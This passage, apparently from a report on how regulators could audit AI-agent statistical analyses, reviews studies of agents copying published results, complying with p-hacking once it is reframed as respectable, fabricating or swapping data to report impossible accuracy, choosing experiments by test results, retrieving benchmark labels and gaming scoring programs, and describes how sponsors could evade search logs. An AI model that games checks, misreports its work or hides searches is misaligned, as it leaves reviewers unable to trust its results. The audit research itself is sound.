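|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, paper and instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues report that the instruction lowered accuracy from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. But the 100% comes from runs without the paper, and the 90% from runs with it. Among runs that included the paper, the instruction made Codex much less accurate and Claude Code slightly more accurate, by two answers out of 30 (ten tasks, three runs each). Claude Code's accuracy fell mostly because of the paper alone, since it tended to copy the published number when it could not calculate one.

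Kohler and colleagues had the same problem in early versions of their system, where agents that could see the results often copied them. They solved it by blanking out the numbers in the tables before the agents started and using an ordinary program to compare the answers afterwards. An FDA reviewer could similarly give an agent the data, code and analysis plan but withhold the study report.

The reviewer would also need a list of everything the agent changed to make the code run. Correcting a file path should not affect the results, but installing a different version of a package can. In the air-pollution studies, the change in S-Plus's default settings affected the results. If the agent edited a formula or dropped records that caused an error, the output would no longer come from the sponsor's program.

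## Experiments in which AI analysts were given the same data

Several research groups have given many AI agents the same dataset and question, let each agent choose its own analysis, and compared the answers. This differs from having an agent re-run a sponsor's program, where it has a finished analysis to follow.

### Three datasets and five sets of instructions

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run by agents built on four language models. The agents used football data to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and data from a randomised trial by the research group METR to test whether AI tools made programmers slower. They also used a series of US election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. Each task had a fixed estimand, so the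 agents could not disagree merely because they were measuring different things.

The instructions came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, one much more forcefully than the other. Each agent then cleaned the data, chose and fitted its models, and stated whether the hypothesis was supported.

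A separate AI model audited every run. It read the full transcript, including each command and its output, and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or no proper measure of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

| Instruction | Runs the auditor excluded |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis probably true | 22% |
| Search for support | 53% |
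| Search for support, stated more forcefully | 57% |

Exclusion rates also varied by model, from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have missed some errors it tends to make as an analyst.

The instructions strongly affected the conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most forceful instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 points for the programming trial. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed these differences but did not eliminate them.

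In the election data, the agents differed in how many covariates they used, which type of regression they fitted, how they calculated standard errors, and how they combined surveys from different years. Even among runs that passed the audit, some estimates were positive and others negative. In the football data, the agents differed mainly in whether they used linear or logistic regression, how they allowed for related observations, and how they handled the rarity of red cards.

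The widest gap came from a randomised trial. Randomisation alone could not control the false positive rate, because the agents had the finished data with the treatment groups labelled and no analysis plan to follow. They could decide how to model differences between programmers, what to do with zeros and which covariates to include. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gap varied between datasets because some underlying effects were stronger than others.

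### Human teams disagree too

The football data came from *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), in which 29 teams of human researchers analyzed it. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Human analysts already disagreed in this way, but AI agents make the disagreement much easier to exploit. Organising a study like the one with 29 human teams takes months or years, and all 29 teams reported their results, whereas a company can run 29 AI analyses privately and submit one. If a company hopes to find no significant effect, and each analysis independently has a 9-in-29 chance of finding none, five analyses have an 84% chance of producing at least one such result.

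### When the agents refused

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would help with p-hacking, which means searching for a specification that gives a significant p-value. They ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect.

Both agents refused when the researchers asked outright for a significant result, and called the request misconduct. But they carried out much the same search when the researchers presented it as a respectable statistical exercise, and returned inflated results.

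An agency therefore cannot rely on an AI agent's refusals to prevent specification search. The agent may refuse someone who openly asks for misconduct, but a statistician who believes that a search is good practice will describe it that way, and the agent will probably comply.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

The group whose agents re-ran 54 published papers also studied how agents design an analysis themselves. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods an agent chooses separately from the conclusion it draws from the estimates. The agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed.

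Claude Code and Codex each did the whole task 20 times with neutral instructions. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run and Codex fitted 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Most confidence intervals included zero for both agents and humans.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with two other instructions. In one, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In the other, they told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

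| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates changed much less. The share of estimates that were significant in the direction of the hypothesis rose from about 19% to 26%, a difference that could be chance. Its methods did change; for example, it controlled for the type of welfare state in 25% of its models, down from 65%.

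Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip mainly to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes. Only eight plans did so when the agent had to select supporting results.

Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Since 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, at least ten of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one must have done so. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule had supported it. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, and one run used a looser count instead of the non-significant test that its own plan had made primary. Someone other than the agent therefore has to apply a written rule for it to protect a decision.

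### How much of a hint is enough

In these experiments, telling an agent what its user believes generally had little effect. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, describing the hypothesis as true or false changed the results far less than telling the agent to look for support. Alizadeh's group found no clear effect on either estimates or verdicts. But that experiment had 20 runs per instruction, so it could reliably detect a hint's effect only if the hint raised support from 10% to about 50%. A smaller effect is possible and could still matter to a regulator.

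Evidence is mixed on whether human analysts' prior beliefs are associated with their results. The football study found little association. A later reanalysis of the immigration study did find a link, though it looks small in the comparison by Alizadeh and colleagues. Teams that favoured tougher immigration laws reported significant negative effects in 28% of their models, compared with 25% for neutral teams.

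The studies seem to differ on whether AI analysts follow explicit instructions. Asher's agents refused them, Claude Code followed them in Alizadeh's experiment, and Codex hardly changed its verdicts. Differences between the models may explain some of this. Wording probably matters too, because Bertran's and Alizadeh's instructions called for defensible analyses, and Asher's agents complied once a request sounded legitimate.

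An instruction can lead agents to false findings even when it favours no particular hypothesis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked them for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, both far more recent than the models in the other studies. These agents could choose the question as well as the method, so they had more ways to find a significant result than Bertran's agents did. Some tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but the correction was inadequate because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

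A user can also get the desired answer without hinting at it, by repeating the analysis and selecting a run. With neutral instructions, two of Claude Code's 20 runs supported the immigration hypothesis. A sponsor could submit one of them, and its transcript would contain nothing improper. A reviewer would need to know about the other 19 runs to detect the selection.

### From social science to drugs and pollution

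None of these experiments used a drug application or a pollution study, so applying their results to regulation requires some inference. In a pivotal trial with a plan as detailed as Lilly's for tirzepatide, most of the choices on which Bertran's agents differed are already fixed.

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the written specification of one of the 29 human teams that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team had left unstated did not change the conclusion. They tested only one specification, but the result fits the London eye study, in which a detailed plan removed most of the disagreement over which eyes to include.

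A plan also has to cover how the data are prepared. Alizadeh's group asked two agents to recalculate 72 coefficients from an earlier paper on immigration. Both agents matched every coefficient exactly when given the original code, but only about 1% or fewer when given just a description of the methods. The earlier paper had left out several choices, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the income data. These choices changed the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000.

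Observational studies of drug safety leave far more choices to the analyst. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates for the same drug and side effect changed direction or significance depending on the study design and database. The estimate of pollution's effect across 90 cities also depended on how closely the model followed seasonal changes. But the Six Cities results barely changed on reanalysis, so an agency should not assume that every observational result would change substantially under a different analysis.

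The verdict is also less constrained in environmental regulation. A drug trial's plan can tie success to one p-value, but the EPA has to judge many studies together and explain in words whether they show harm. If an AI agent drafts that explanation, the EPA would be wise to check it against the estimates, because Claude Code's conclusions reversed even though its estimates changed little.

An agency could measure how fragile a submitted result is by giving 100 AI agents the same data and neutral instructions, then comparing the submitted estimate with theirs. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, proposes a number for this comparison, the m-value.

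Close agreement between agents would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent human teams, because agents with the same habits can make the same errors, as can happen in double programming. In the immigration study, the two agents' models resembled each other more than they resembled the human teams' models. Both agents also rarely included Eastern European countries, whereas a quarter of the human teams included them.

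### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to correct a p-value after an agent has searched through possible analyses. Like a null run, the method repeats the agent's whole procedure, but on random subsamples of the real data instead of data without an effect. It is meant to test whether the agent is more likely to choose its reported analysis when that analysis looks significant.

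Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. The auditor draws many subsamples and runs the agent's saved code on each one, which is quick. The auditor then sorts the subsamples by whether the code gives a p-value of 0.03 or less, and runs the agent afresh on some from each group. If *a*₁ is how often the agent chooses the same analysis in the favourable group, and *a*₀ is how often it does so in the other, then

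corrected p-value = *p* × *a*₁ / [*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀].

If the agent chooses the analysis in 80% of the favourable subsamples and 30% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.291), or about 0.076, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. If *a*₁ and *a*₀ are equal, the p-value stays at 0.03.

In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The researchers also tested it on the immigration data with GPT-6-Luna, which explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose to report an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the agent's own account of how much it limited its search.

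Like any rerun, the correction does not account for changes that a user made to the instructions after seeing early output. The auditor also has to trust the agent's description of its analysis when deciding whether two runs chose the same one. The method needs independent units, such as separate patients, and does not cover time series or spatial data, so it could not currently be used on the daily death counts in the 90-city study.

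The correction also assumes that the chosen analysis would have given a valid p-value if someone had specified it in advance. It would not reveal that a pollution model had left out smoking, and neither would a null run on shuffled data.

### Setting agents to break a claim

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that anyone who uses an agent to support a claim from observational data should also have it search for ways the claim could fail. Reviewers would receive the data and runnable code, and could use their own agents to test the main result.

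In one experiment, two AI agents analyzed the same US health survey with opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no association. Both were allowed to use only defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent's p-value was 0.0006 and the second's was 0.855.

The two results conflict less than one would think from those p-values. For a rise of 10 nanomoles per litre in vitamin D, the first agent estimated a fall of 0.045 points on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. The first estimate, itself tiny, lies inside that interval, so the less precise analysis the second agent chose could not rule it out. A reviewer would learn more from comparing the estimates on the same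 scale than from comparing the verdicts.

The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. An agent told to refute a claim can search for a non-significant result as easily as another can search for a significant one. A company facing a stricter pollution limit could run thousands of reanalyses of the study behind the limit and publish only the few in which the effect disappears. Critics should therefore have to log their searches too.

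Checks would help more if they were agreed on beforehand and each targeted a specific error. In a study of daily deaths, an agent could test whether higher pollution next week is associated with more deaths this week, after adjusting for current and past pollution. Future pollution cannot cause earlier deaths, so a clear association would suggest that the model had not fully separated the effects of pollution from those of season or weather. The agent would have to report the result either way.

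No such check can detect every unmeasured influence, so Fa and Culjak argue that an agent's findings should count only as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. This standard is reasonable for a new drug, which a sponsor can test in a randomised trial. The EPA has no such option for air pollution, and could hardly ever act on evidence about long-term exposure if it applied the standard strictly.

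### POPPER and the cost of many tests

An agent that runs one check after another creates its own multiple-testing problem. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system designed to control this problem. POPPER takes a hypothesis, identifies something that should be true if the hypothesis is right, and tests for it in existing data. It keeps designing and running new tests until it has enough evidence or gives up.

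POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which works like the payout on a fair bet of one dollar. If there is no effect, the average payout is at most one dollar. A standard conversion is

e = 1 / (2√*p*).

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The system multiplies the e-values from successive tests, like a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet. If every bet is fair, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The system can therefore stop whenever the product reaches 20 and keep its false positive rate at or below 5%, however many tests it has run.

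For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 give e-values of 5, 2.5 and about 1.8. Their product is about 22, so the system would accept the hypothesis after the third test. Being able to stop at any time requires a stricter standard for a single test, which would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself.

In a comparison that Fa and Culjak cite, POPPER judged hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time. But its error control depends on every bet being fair, given the information the agent already has. If the agent finds a pattern in a group of patients and then designs a test for it in the same patients, the bet is biased towards the hypothesis. The same happens if the agent tries several versions of a test and reports the best one. With ten independent versions and no real effect, the average payout rises from $1 to about $2.80,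 and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

A test can also be statistically sound and still provide little evidence about the hypothesis. Fa and Culjak cite one of POPPER's false positives, in which an agent could mistake a significant link between a DNA variant and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell for evidence of regulation. The e-value limits how often chance produces such a link, but someone still has to judge what the link means.

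A drug-safety agency could keep the bets fairer by using different patients for each test, for instance one insurer's records for the first and another's for the second. It would also have to settle the details of each test before opening the next set of records. Even then, if doctors everywhere give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug may look harmful in each database for the same reason, and multiplying the e-values will make a false conclusion look stronger.

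## What reviewers can detect from a report, from code and from a search log

A reviewer needs a search log to see the analyses that a sponsor tried but did not report. Several groups have measured how much a log helps, mostly in machine-learning research, where they could plant a fault and count how often reviewers found it.

### Four faults in automated research

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can each plan a machine-learning project, run the experiments and write a paper about them. The study looked for four faults: choosing easy test problems, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures of accuracy, and running several experiments but reporting the one that did best on the test data. The last fault, which the paper calls post-hoc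 selection, is a form of specification search.

They invented a task so that the AI models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. For instance, it might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to learn the rule from labelled examples, tune its method on a second set (the validation data) and measure its accuracy on a third (the test data).

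To check for leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a system that had not trained on them should score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no case of either system training on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up. Some of the papers from these runs did not mention the change. The researchers knew that 100% was impossible because they had flipped the labels, but a regulator seldom knows the right answer in advance.

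Both systems score their own experiments and build on the one they judge best. Luo and colleagues examined whether test results influenced that judgement. They took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test accuracy, reversed the order of the test results without changing anything else, and had each system choose again. A system that ignored the test data would have chosen as before. The table shows how often each system picked the highest- and lowest-ranked experiments, in 200 trials per column.

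| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test performance influenced both systems, but it influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more. This design would break the EMA's rule that developers may use test data only once, but a reader could not tell that from the finished paper.

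### With the paper alone, and with the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an outsider could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' real work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. An AI classifier built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

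| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test problems | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Selective measures of accuracy | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the classifier did hardly better than a coin toss. For post-hoc selection, the logs and code raised the share of real cases it caught from 32% to 67%. It also wrongly accused 27% of the clean projects, compared with 25% before. (The prompt in the appendix for this fault ends by asking about data leakage, probably through a copying slip. If the classifier received that wording, 70% may understate what it could do.)

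At these error rates, if 100 of 1,000 submissions involved post-hoc selection, the classifier would flag 67 of them and 243 of the other 900, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong. An agency could use the classifier to decide which logs a person should read first, but could not reasonably reject a submission on the basis of a flag alone.

Better models have since improved on this. In *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), 17 AI researchers marked breaches of research integrity in 60 records of AI research projects, which averaged about 800 steps each. A pair of AI auditors, one proposing breaches and the other checking them, found 83% of the marked breaches, and 87% of the breaches the pair reported matched a marked one. Siow and colleagues say that high-stakes uses still need human review.

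Luo and colleagues supplied the logs and code together, so their figures do not show whether code alone would have been enough. A small experiment with human reviewers suggests that it would not. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that saves a record of every step. The researchers took a paper based on the system's work, inserted errors that misrepresented the results, and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and reported a total of 21 problems, one of which matched an inserted error. The other four also had the full record and an AI assistant that could search it. They reported a total of 33 problems, 14 of which matched.

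The second group had two advantages at once, and each group had only four people. In a further test that kept the auditor the same, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from one of the system's projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that had been altered, and equals 1 for a perfect auditor. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the record, which includes the code, and 0.268 with only the report.

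### One hundred models, one report

A reviewer who found any of these faults would object to it. A log matters even more when the reported analysis has nothing wrong with it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou created many such cases for *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, published in July 2026.

The researchers chose four questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether gut bacteria are linked to body weight. For each question, they assigned AI agents one of two opposing beliefs, such as that immigration laws should be much tougher or much looser. All the instructions asked for a rigorous analysis, and none told an agent to aim for a particular result.

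Every agent worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten models, looked at the results and planned the next ten. After 100 models, it picked one to report. Each of the four questions had 20 agents for each belief, and together the agents produced 160 reports.

The agents' reports differed in line with their assigned beliefs, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. In the experiments described earlier, a stated belief had little clear effect, but here the instructions repeated the agent's belief in every round, and the agent had 100 results to choose from. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

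A second AI agent first checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. An AI model from a different company then judged whether the analysis had a serious methodological error, and passed 86% of the reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics applied the same criterion to a sample of 40 reports. Three of them reviewed each report, and a majority of the three passed 78% of the sample. The human reviewers saw a summary of each analysis's outcome, sample, covariates and method, but no record of the other 99 models.

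Code would not have helped reviewers much. The instructions required each agent to write a clean script that reproduced its chosen result, left out every other model and contained no comments. An agency that asks only for a program that reproduces the reported number may receive a very similar script.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still disagreed, which could only have come from how they searched and what they chose to report. They also still disagreed on the real data when the researchers fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance, so the disagreement did not depend only on agents defining the question differently.

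An agent can reach a result that suits its belief by trying more analyses of the kind that favour the belief (exploration) or by picking a favourable result at the end (selection). To separate the two, Miao and colleagues compared the average result of each group of agents round by round. They counted any widening of the gap between groups from the first round to the tenth as exploration, and any further widening from the tenth-round average to the reported results as selection.

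In the immigration data, results depended heavily on whether an agent measured the number of immigrants already living in a country or the number arriving. Estimates based on arrivals tended to show that immigration increases support for welfare, while estimates based on the existing immigrant population tended to show the opposite. Pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using arrivals and 0.62 times the odds of using the existing population, compared with agents on the other side, so the set of models they tried was already skewed before they chose among them. Across all the choices the researchers recorded, those that pro-immigration agents favoured generally gave more positive results, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

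A log that kept only each agent's shortlist of ten models would hide most of this. Even a complete log needs careful reading, because an agent that has explored mainly favourable models can report one that is typical of that set and appear to have chosen fairly.

### Measuring how unusual a result is

Most submissions today come without a search log. Miao and colleagues propose judging a reported result by its m-value, which measures how often other reasonable analyses of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. A p-value instead measures how often chance would give such a result if the same analysis were run on new data.

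Let *t*₀ be the reported result, and let *T* be the result of an analysis path drawn at random from a reference set of acceptable paths. Then

m = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}.

The factor of two allows for results that are unusually high or low, as in a two-sided p-value. If the reported path is a random draw from the reference set, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A very small m-value therefore suggests that the analyst did not pick the path at random.

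For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues built the reference set using three groups of 20 agents. Two groups had opposing beliefs, and the third had no stated belief. The agents ran 100 models each, producing about 6,000 paths. An AI reviewer removed those with serious errors, which left 4,392. The researchers call this procedure Agentic Bootstrap.

Suppose a research team reports a strongly negative effect, and 66 of the 4,392 paths give a result at least as far in the same direction. Then

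m = 2 × 66 / 4,392 ≈ 0.03.

One real analysis by an anti-immigration team had an m-value of 0.03. Its estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero, so the p-value was tiny, but very few of the agents' paths gave a result that extreme.

The estimate of 0.03 is less precise than it would be if the 4,392 paths were independent, because an agent bases each round on the last, so paths from the same run resemble one another. With independent paths, the standard error would be about 0.004. At the extreme, if all the paths in a run gave the same result, there would be only 60 independent observations and the standard error would be about 0.03, as large as the m-value itself. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs when they calculate the uncertainty.

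They applied the measure to 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the reference set. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human teams' fell below that threshold, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The reference set cost about $100 in computing, or $1.68 per run, and can be reused for any result reported on the same question.

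Miao and colleagues read these figures as a sign of substantial selective reporting. The figures could also arise because human researchers use methods that the agents seldom try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that does not appear in the reference set, and the researchers may have had good reasons for some of those choices.

### When the unusual analysis is the better one

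The m-value depends on who builds the reference set. If a sponsor in the example above could add 1,000 near-copies of its own analysis, the m-value would rise from 0.03 to 2 × 1,066 / 5,392, or about 0.40. Adding many similar curves distorts an average of dose-response models in the same way. The m-value also depends on the mix of beliefs among the agents. Agents with strong opposing views usually produce a wider range of results than neutral ones, which makes any given result look less extreme.

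Miao and colleagues reply that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared reference set, so anyone who reports one must fix and publish the procedure behind it. They also rebuilt the set with agents from a different company. The two versions ranked the human analyses in nearly the same order and agreed for 93% of them on whether the m-value was below 0.05. That agreement is reassuring, but less so than it sounds, because the two versions disagreed on about 63 analyses and the original flagged only about 121.

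Someone also has to decide which analysis paths are acceptable. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, discusses a paper with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman on multiverse analysis, which means running one dataset through many defensible analyses. Hullman sees no reason why researchers should find it easier to agree on a whole set of analyses than on one. The set may also mix different estimands. For example, a country's existing immigrant population and its yearly arrivals could affect attitudes differently, so two models that disagree may both be right. Mixed estimands should be less of a problem in a drug trial, since the protocol already defines the estimand. To limit the influence of any one judge, Miao and colleagues used a reviewer from a different company than the analyst, repeated its verdicts three times, and compared it with human experts.

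A more serious objection is that the most common analysis may not be the right one. Hullman warns against treating a result's frequency as evidence that it is correct, and worries that routine checks of this kind could filter out innovative research. In the 90-city air-pollution study, for example, a reference set based on researchers' habits at the time would probably have clustered around the published estimate of 0.41%, and an expert who had corrected the software settings and found 0.27% might have looked like the outlier.

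Miao and colleagues present the m-value as a diagnostic that shows whether a result is typical, not whether it is true. If an agency used it that way, it would respond to a low m-value by asking the sponsor to explain its unusual method, which an expert with a better method should be able to do. But a high m-value might reassure reviewers too easily, because every analysis path in the set can share a flaw, such as omitting a factor that nobody recorded.

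A sponsor that knows about the m-value can also work around it. Suppose 20% of acceptable paths show a significant benefit from a drug, and the sponsor searches until it finds one that is only just significant. Every more favourable path counts as at least as extreme, so the m-value is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 and the result looks ordinary. This works unless fewer than 2.5% of acceptable paths are significant in the drug's favour. Unlike the m-value alone, the full distribution would show a reviewer that four in five paths had no significant benefit.

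Finally, building a reference set requires access to the data. In another post, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), Hullman argues that AI makes it trivial to test whether published results are reproducible, at least where researchers can make their data public. They cannot do so with patients' records or the Six Cities questionnaires. The FDA receives the data from pivotal trials and could build a reference set itself, provided the AI ran on computers approved for confidential records. The EPA often lacks the data behind the studies it relies on, so it would need the original researchers, or a trusted body like the Health Effects Institute, to run the agents.

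### What a log has to record

Unlike an m-value, which compares a result with what other analysts might have done, a log records what the analyst actually did. The table lists what a log must contain for a reviewer to reconstruct a search.

| Entry in the log | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every execution, including crashes and discarded results | How many attempts came before the reported one |
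| Every dataset, file and web page the agent opened | Whether it used test data or looked up the answer |
| All instructions, including changes people made along the way | Whether anyone steered it towards a result |
| Model version, tools, software settings and random seeds | How to repeat the search fairly |
| The execution that produced each reported number | Whether the number belongs to the analysis described |
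| The time of each step | Whether the plan came before the results |

Discarded results are the most important entry in a search log for detecting specification search. *ProbeAudit* (2026), a paper on how AI scientists choose their experiments, points out that a record of only the winning choice cannot show whether the evidence supported it or the system was lucky. It recommends that an agent declare the candidates it will consider, its measure of success and its budget before it sees any results, so that a reviewer can check the log against this declaration.

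Researchers have already found serious problems by checking records of data access. In a project on protein mutations, Queen and colleagues had told their system to avoid the test data, but the AI assistant later found that the system had downloaded them and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers had saved a copy of the work at the end of each round, so they could go back to the fifth, block the download and continue from there. They also dropped a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison after finding that it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. In the experiments by Siow and colleagues, agents could access the test files but were told not to use them to develop a method. On a set of machine-learning competitions, agents exploited test cases or gamed the scoring program in 88% of runs.

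Reviewers can easily overlook whether each number comes from the right source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had people check 256 numbers from 18 AI-written papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted 87–95% of these. The group also built a program that looks for a matching result in the right context, and 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were sound. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also sound, so a missing link is a reason to ask the sponsor about a number, not proof of an error. Reviewers would not have to infer each number's source if the log recorded it from the start.

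The log should also record actions separately from explanations, because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Reviewers need to be able to find the relevant evidence in a log. When Queen and colleagues had three AI auditors examine the records of an ordinary coding agent, all three missed that a report had dropped an important warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to measure the model's final accuracy. The evidence was in the record, but it was scattered across separate experiments. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes the demanding standard that checking a claim should take far less effort than producing it. A system fails this standard if reviewers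 have to rerun the experiments or piece together its reasoning from raw logs. Baggerly and Coombes had to do this kind of reconstruction for the Duke models without any log.

### Searching outside the log

A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. After a search, a sponsor could delete unfavourable runs or ask an AI model to write a tidy history of the work. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) therefore recommends marking which parts of a record the system wrote as it worked and which parts someone reconstructed later.

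Reviewers can detect later changes to a search log if the logging program computes a hash for each entry as the work happens. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the entry. The program includes the previous entry's hash in each calculation, so changing or deleting one entry changes every hash after it. The sponsor sends the latest hash to the agency or another outside body every hour or every day. When the full log arrives, the reviewer recalculates the hashes and compares them with those the sponsor sent. The agency does not need to see confidential data during the search, because a hash does not reveal an entry's contents.

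Sealing a log protects only the entries in it. A sponsor could copy the dataset to a second computer, run 900 analyses there without logging them, and find a favourable one. It could then start a new agent on the official computer, with instructions that sound neutral but lead to that analysis. The log of that run would be complete, correctly sealed and very short. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

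An auditor could look for signs of this by replaying the agent from its logged instructions. If the agent chose an unusual analysis on its first official attempt but chooses it in only two of 200 replays, the sponsor should explain the difference. A sponsor could avoid suspicion by writing instructions specific enough that the agent would usually choose that analysis. The reviewer would then have to ask where the instructions came from, and they might have come from a conversation that nobody recorded.

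Controlling access to the data gives stronger protection than inspecting the log. In a blinded trial, an independent party could hold the treatment assignments and release them only into a computing environment that records everything. Nobody could then search the unblinded results before the release, and anyone who wanted to search them privately afterwards would have to get the assignments out of that environment. The sponsor would still have to disclose any earlier look at unblinded data, such as an interim analysis.

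If data are already in circulation, a search log cannot prove that the sponsor had not searched them before logging began. Thousands of researchers may have copies of a public health survey or a city's daily death counts, and an AI model may have read published analyses of them during training. The reviewer can ask for a test on data that the sponsor could not have had when it locked its model, such as deaths that had not yet happened.

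## Disease forecasts from an AI search system, tested on later data

In the winter of 2025–26, Google tested an optimising AI system by filing weekly forecasts of US hospital admissions before anyone knew the outcome. Because the admissions had not happened yet, they could not influence the model, however many versions Google tried. An earlier test on past data had made the system look better than it was.

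### Two thousand programs per search

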